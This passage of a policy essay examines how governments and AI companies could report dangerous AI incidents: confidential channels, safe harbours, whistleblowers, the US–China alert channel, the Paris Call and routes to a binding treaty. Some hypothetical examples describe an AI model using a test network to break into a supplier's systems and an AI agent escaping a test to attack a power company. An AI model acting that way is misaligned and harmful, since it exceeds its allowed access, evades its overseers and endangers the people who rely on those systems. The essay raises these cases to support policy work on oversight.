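| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

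In the third version, about a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel. The rival can no longer gain much by speeding up after every public warning, so both kinds of developer report more often. Increasing the reward for reporting also produces more warnings, but the rival then always speeds up, and the harm from the extra racing outweighs the benefit to defenders.

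Nobody has measured these effects in the AI industry. The model also assumes that the rival never learns of a confidential report, so a leak would bring back the original problem. Still, the result is a good reason to offer a private channel before offering large rewards.

If a report is confidential, the public can't tell whether officials acted on it. A treaty could address this by setting a date on which officials must either publish a summary or give an independent reviewer their reasons for waiting.

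Trade secrets need similar protection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says that concern about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. For AI incidents, it suggests categories detailed enough to be useful but not so detailed that a rare combination identifies the company. That balance will be hard to find because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A notice about an unusually large model that was good at biology might identify its maker immediately.

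### Protection from blame and lawsuits

GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which a company may get a smaller penalty, or none, if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. A company can be disqualified if the violation is serious or it acted in bad faith.

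Suppose a company discovers that it left a test network connected to the internet and that its model used the connection to enter a supplier's system. The company might avoid a fine if it reports this within days, but it would get no protection if it deletes the logs and the supplier exposes the break-in three months later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses, which have no victim whose claim the protection would weaken.

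The best precedent is probably aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to a European regulation that requires people to report safety problems, protects them from punishment, and removes their names from the reports. This example shows that mandatory reporting and protection for those who report can work together, but not how many more people report as a result. The comparison is also limited because a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit has more to hide than an airline mechanic.

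For AI, a sensible compromise would keep the report itself out of court but let victims sue using other evidence. The protection would also have to cover the company's internal investigation, or lawyers would still have a reason to keep the investigation short.

Legal protection matters less when everyone faces the same danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have a shared interest in revealing, or when the systems offer safe harbours or other incentives. The encryption weaknesses are a good example of such a shared risk, but a company that has secretly ignored its own safety rules has no shared interest in revealing that.

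### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about an incident that their company or government is hiding. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. The whistleblowers came from 15 industries, and at least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed. Three of the cases involved the NSA.

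Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and rewards like those from US financial regulators, which pay 10–30% of the penalty that results from a tip. The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

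The sample includes only people who succeeded, most of them well known, so it can't show how many potential whistleblowers stayed silent or whether a reward would have persuaded them. A reward set as a percentage of a fine would also be worthless if governments aren't fined for hiding an event, as is the case under the health rules.

Whistleblowers are also often slow. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. That is fast enough to expose a company that routinely hides incidents, but far too slow to help with a theft of model weights.

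Existing whistleblower laws may not protect the people who know most. American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that such a danger is difficult to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the risks and their timing. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Even that rule would probably not protect an employee who sent classified information to an international body, unless the treaty required governments to allow such disclosures.

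Some companies have internal reporting channels. xAI promises employees anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, a policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found "fairly light on details". An employee who doubts that managers will act needs somewhere else to report. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, and by the last report the share had risen above 80%.

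### Discovery by outsiders

Independent detection makes concealment more likely to be discovered, which makes every penalty more effective. In health, unofficial reports prompted most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations, according to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*. The same paper warns that rumours often lack the detail responders need, and that false rumours can bring unwarranted sanctions, mostly on poor countries that can't quickly disprove them.

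GovAI found that the public learned of the recent AI incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that had been attacked and the AI companies themselves. Outside researchers could find more if they did not risk being sued. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes legal protections for people who test systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly.

Outsiders are much less likely to detect a discovery that stays inside a laboratory than a break-in. Rules that depend on outside detection will therefore work best for break-ins and worst for the early warnings that would be most valuable. On 28 November 2026, a week before the joint statement, Cook, a mathematics consultant who knows the field well, discussed rumours that AI companies were holding back dangerous results and gave a reason to doubt them (*Cryptography in the Age of AI*, 2026).

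### Help for those who report, penalties for those who don't

The evidence that offering help increases reporting comes mainly from meningitis in Africa, where reporting rose after WHO helped to offer subsidised vaccine. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that WHO introduced a standard reporting method at the same time, which could explain part of the rise. But the method should have made the most difference in countries where meningitis was common, and the rise was larger elsewhere, so the vaccine offer probably did contribute.

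Offers of help can also distort behaviour. One Health Trust (2011) warns that countries may cut their own disease surveillance if they can count on assistance once they report. Saak and Hennessy (2016) point out in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* that local health agencies may ask for help strategically when it is scarce. An AI body would need to check requests before sending its few specialists.

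A country without its own AI industry might value emergency security engineers, early software fixes and spare computing power for its hospitals. The United States and China already have most of these. Their main benefit from reporting would be prompt notices from each other, and either could stop reporting as soon as it thought the other was cheating.

Penalties are easier to impose on companies than on governments. A regulator can set a larger fine for hiding an incident than for the incident itself, which gives a company a reason to report even a serious mistake. The regulator would also have to require companies to keep logs and monitor their models, because otherwise they could avoid the fine by not looking for incidents.

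No one can fine a powerful government in the same way. Malani and Laxminarayan's result suggests that countries could instead restrict AI services from any state that refuses outside checks, whether or not it has reported an incident. Such a state would then lose little more by reporting one, and it could regain its market by accepting checks. But governments might use the rule to protect their own AI companies from competition.

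### Warnings that help an attacker

Even a warning with no technical details reveals that an attack is possible, which may persuade a rival to start looking for it.

A warning can still be worthwhile if it leaves some facts out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some contests information helps a defender only if the attacker doesn't receive it. In others, a public message that reveals only some of the facts can help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, which full disclosure cannot do. The proofs show that such contests exist, but they don't establish that any particular warning is safe.

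Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described two new attacks found with the company's Mythos Preview model, neither of which affected any system in use. The later findings do affect cryptography in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to them and withheld their methods and exact dates of discovery. The public learned which newer standards remain safe, so people could protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work.

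The dispute is about whether the research should also slow down. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The joint statement of 5 December did not announce a pause. It defended such research as a way to give defenders time and promised stronger safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks.

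The day before, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, which welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and called responsible disclosure essential. But Goldwasser distinguished caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery, and argued that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay within one country or a few companies. The joint statement cites this argument. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies also gain from continuing their research, so none of them is neutral.

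Goldwasser's point about containment is persuasive. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too. The point is a weaker argument against a short pause, because even a few months' delay could help if defenders used the time to replace vulnerable systems. The value of a pause depends on how close foreign researchers are to finding such weaknesses, and the companies and the NSA may not know that.

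The same facts are a reason not to keep other governments uninformed for long. Replacing encryption across a country's banks, hospitals and ministries takes years, and late notice delays the start of that work. An international notice could tell every government which systems to replace and how urgently. Technical details could go only to the people who must fix those systems, and the discoverers could keep the method of attack to themselves.

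Governments might not spend billions responding to a warning they couldn't check, especially one from a rival. A few cryptographers from several countries could examine the evidence in a secure room and vouch for the conclusion, but each would then know something that their own country's intelligence service would want to learn.

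## What have governments agreed, and could binding duties follow?

As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically requires governments to warn one another about dangerous AI incidents. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, and the six countries that signed a declaration in Paris have promised to share alerts, but both arrangements are voluntary. A binding duty could be short enough to draft in weeks. The main obstacle is that the US government, which would have the most to report, opposes global regulation of AI.

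### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The arrangement ended with the change of US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to resume talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

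On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal did not cover the two countries' dispute over chip exports (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving it out was probably wise, because a warning system tied to chips would have had to wait for a much harder negotiation.

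Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

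| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and wants every US document to call AI "super intelligence" instead. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to do so but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese statement still says AI. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but a treaty would need to define whichever term it used.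 Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a reader could take "SI incidents" to exclude everything that happened in 2026.

The White House did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

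In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let either one promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Nothing in these remarks suggests that either country would have a duty to send alerts.

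A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough for an alert, or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

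Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a power company in Guangdong. Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American servers. A message from the US government in the next few hours could prevent a dangerous mistake, but the American official who learns of the escape needs to know whether it qualifies for notification and whom to call. The Chinese official who receives the message needs to know what to ask for, perhaps the servers' addresses and confirmation that the company has stopped the agent. The two governments could settle these questions in an agreement a few pages long.

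### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

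The clearest result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans must be involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said the two countries would develop joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

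The promised November round of the AI dialogue took place if the leaders' own meeting counts as a round. The Korea Times thought the White House probably meant that meeting. Two days before it, the governments had not announced a date for separate talks. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's comments afterwards mentioned the incident channel, so it may not be working yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

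Relations remained cool. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two countries' armed forces may get a better line of communication sooner. In September their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military officers could use such a line to send an urgent message about an AI attack, but they would not normally be the first to hear about a failed test at a company.

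### The wider agreements

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can only propose such a framework, and a UN General Assembly resolution would not create a binding duty to report. Member states would have to conclude a treaty to create such a duty.

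The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence and is not supposed to prescribe policy. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a regular meeting for governments and others. Neither body receives urgent notices, although the panel would be well suited to studying the lessons from past incidents.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to an alert system. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. It also reported that a safety group thought the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore warn the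 French government about an incident under the Call, even though the US government has made no such promise.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, is open to countries outside Europe and binds those that ratify it. Each party must report within two years of joining on how it is carrying out the convention, and the parties are to exchange useful information "as appropriate". This exchange is the nearest thing to a binding duty to share news of AI risks, but it has no deadline and focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention also lets governments exempt national security activities, and it mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems, which is the kind of research where the attack on Hugging Face began.

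The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the G7's reporting framework since February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework's name is misleading in this context because a company might describe its procedure for handling incidents without ever reporting one.

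National AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests. They have the technical staff a warning system would need, and many of those staff already know one another, but no agreement obliges the institutes to pass on news of an incident.

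| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Must governments report incidents to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | No | No, but they may |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | The signers promise to share alerts, with no deadline |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No, only a general exchange of information |
| G7 reporting framework | No | No |
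| Network of institutes | No | No |

Domestic laws go further than any of these, since the EU and California at least require companies to report some incidents to a public authority.

### Four routes to a binding duty

The United States and China could turn their channel into a binding agreement and let other countries join or copy it. The Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a good model. The two countries signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. That agreement took effect the day they signed it, and the Soviet Union later made similar ones with France and Britain.

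This is probably the quickest route. A US president can often make such a deal as an executive agreement, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, although a later president could also drop it more easily. Sedensky quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the AI alert system sets a precedent that other countries may follow. Until they do, they would have to rely on Washington and Beijing to pass on warnings. The Soviet–American arrangement also dealt with a narrower problem. Both sides knew what a nuclear explosion was, and both desperately wanted to avoid a war by mistake. The theft of an AI model gives a government less reason to be frank, especially if it suspects the other government of the theft.

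A slightly larger group could include the EU, Britain and other countries with advanced AI companies or large data centres. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests started with a small group. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks, after five years of unsuccessful talks, and it took effect that October. More than 100 other countries later joined. France and China refused and went on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years, so it matters a great deal who joins at the start. A small group without China would not cover many of the leading open-weight models. The six countries in the Paris Call show that a group can be easy to assemble when the two most important governments stay out.

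Governments could instead begin with a framework convention and add a protocol on incidents later. For ozone, this took four years. Countries adopted a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which set limits, in 1987, and the protocol took effect in 1989. For climate change, the equivalent steps took 13 years, from 1992 to 2005. The parties to the Council of Europe's convention could save time by adding a protocol to it, but they would have to extend the treaty from human rights to catastrophic risk and find a way to bring in China.

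The fourth route, an opt-out rule, binds countries without each having to ratify it, but only an organisation whose members have already given it that power can make one. WHO has such a power for disease, and the International Civil Aviation Organization has a similar one for flight safety. WHO's rules would cover an outbreak that someone caused with an AI model's help, but not the theft of model weights or a cyberattack that made nobody ill. No organisation has this power for AI, so governments would first need an ordinary treaty to create it, which would remove most of the time saved.

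An opt-out rule would be more useful for keeping a treaty up to date. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on gases it already covers, and the change normally binds all of them six months later. An AI agreement could state in its main text who must warn whom, and list reportable events in an annex that governments update in a similar way. Countries worried about sovereignty could keep the right to reject individual updates.

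### Negotiating while AI improves

On 20 November, METR, one of the research firms that investigated OpenAI's agents, reported that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and uses mostly software tasks. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for *m* months, the length would reach:

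27 × 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup> hours

The table applies this to negotiations that take as long as some earlier ones did, with a working week of 40 hours.

| Precedent or proposal | Time | Task length by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, from Chernobyl to taking effect | 6 months | About 86 hours, or two weeks |
| Guterres's global framework | 12 months | About 270 hours, or seven weeks |
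| 2024 health amendments, from adoption to taking effect | 16 months | About 590 hours, or 15 weeks |
| Council of Europe convention, from first drafting meeting to adoption | 2 years | About 2,700 hours, or well over a year of work |
| Pandemic Agreement, from the decision to negotiate to adoption | Nearly 3½ years | Too far ahead to estimate |
| Revised health rules, from the request to taking effect | 12 years | Too far ahead to estimate |

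These are extrapolations, and the trend could slow down or speed up. If the doubling time were seven months, the slow end of the range the UN panel cited, the figure after a year would be about 89 hours instead of 270. A model that can do seven weeks of programming is also not necessarily seven times as dangerous as one that can do a week's worth.

A rule that defines a dangerous model by what today's best models can do would probably be out of date before it took effect. The contact points, the deadline and the duty to warn affected countries are more durable because they don't depend on how capable models are, so governments could agree on those first. An agreement would still need triggers, but broad ones such as confirmed theft or loss of control should last longer than a score on a particular test.

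### Sovereignty and the race

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supports dialogue with China but writes that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejects any "globalist scheme of control" and that the US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump repeated this opposition to global rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

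A duty to warn would leave each government free to decide which models its companies may build, and Washington has already accepted the idea of a warning in its deal with Beijing. This is a reasonable reply, but it may not persuade an administration that rejected the 2024 health amendments on similar grounds. Kratsios also worries that a modest body might gain power over time. The text could best address this by limiting the body to passing on warnings and requiring every party's consent before it gained any new power.

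This overlaps with concern about competitiveness. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that it would help China catch up, and in September he was reluctant to add safeguards that might weaken American leadership. A rule on sharing warnings would not directly slow development, but an alert could reveal secrets. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, and warns that distrust could hinder even those. A first agreement might cover only the system's name, the kind of danger, the countries at risk and how to recognise an attack. This information would help both sides without revealing how to build each other's models.

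### Who gets left out

A deal between the AI powers could leave poorer countries subject to rules they did not help write and without access to warnings. A hospital in Peru may run the same software as one in Ohio, but the US–China channel gives Peru's government no right to be told that an AI system is attacking that software. Brookings lists expansion to wider international cooperation among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

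Talks among all UN members would be fairer but would probably take longer. Fairness and speed are easier to reconcile in rules on warnings than in limits on AI development. A small group could write the first text, promise to warn any country at risk, whether or not it had joined, and let others join later on equal terms. A country with no AI industry would have little to report, so membership would be almost no burden. But it would have good reason to complain if the founders kept all the votes on what counts as an incident, or if it received warnings but no help acting on them.

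### Is it too early?

Some people think binding rules should wait until experts understand the risks better. They have a point about definitions, because a treaty would be harder to correct than a state law, and in 2026 regulators and lawyers could not agree whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under laws written a year or two earlier. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that AI leaders' own warnings demand urgent legal work.

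Supporters of quick action point out that governments adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl. Experts drafted it in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. Governments can act that fast when they are frightened, but it took a disaster to frighten them, and they already had decades of experience with reactors and a text to work from. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on which events to report and what information to exchange.

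Chernobyl is therefore a reason to start drafting before a disaster. Governments could draft guidelines of that kind for AI now, without binding themselves, and test them on real incidents through the US–China channel or the network of institutes. The danger is that the guidelines stay voluntary, as the declarations on biological research have since 1986. Governments could reduce that danger by setting a date on which they must decide whether to make the guidelines binding.
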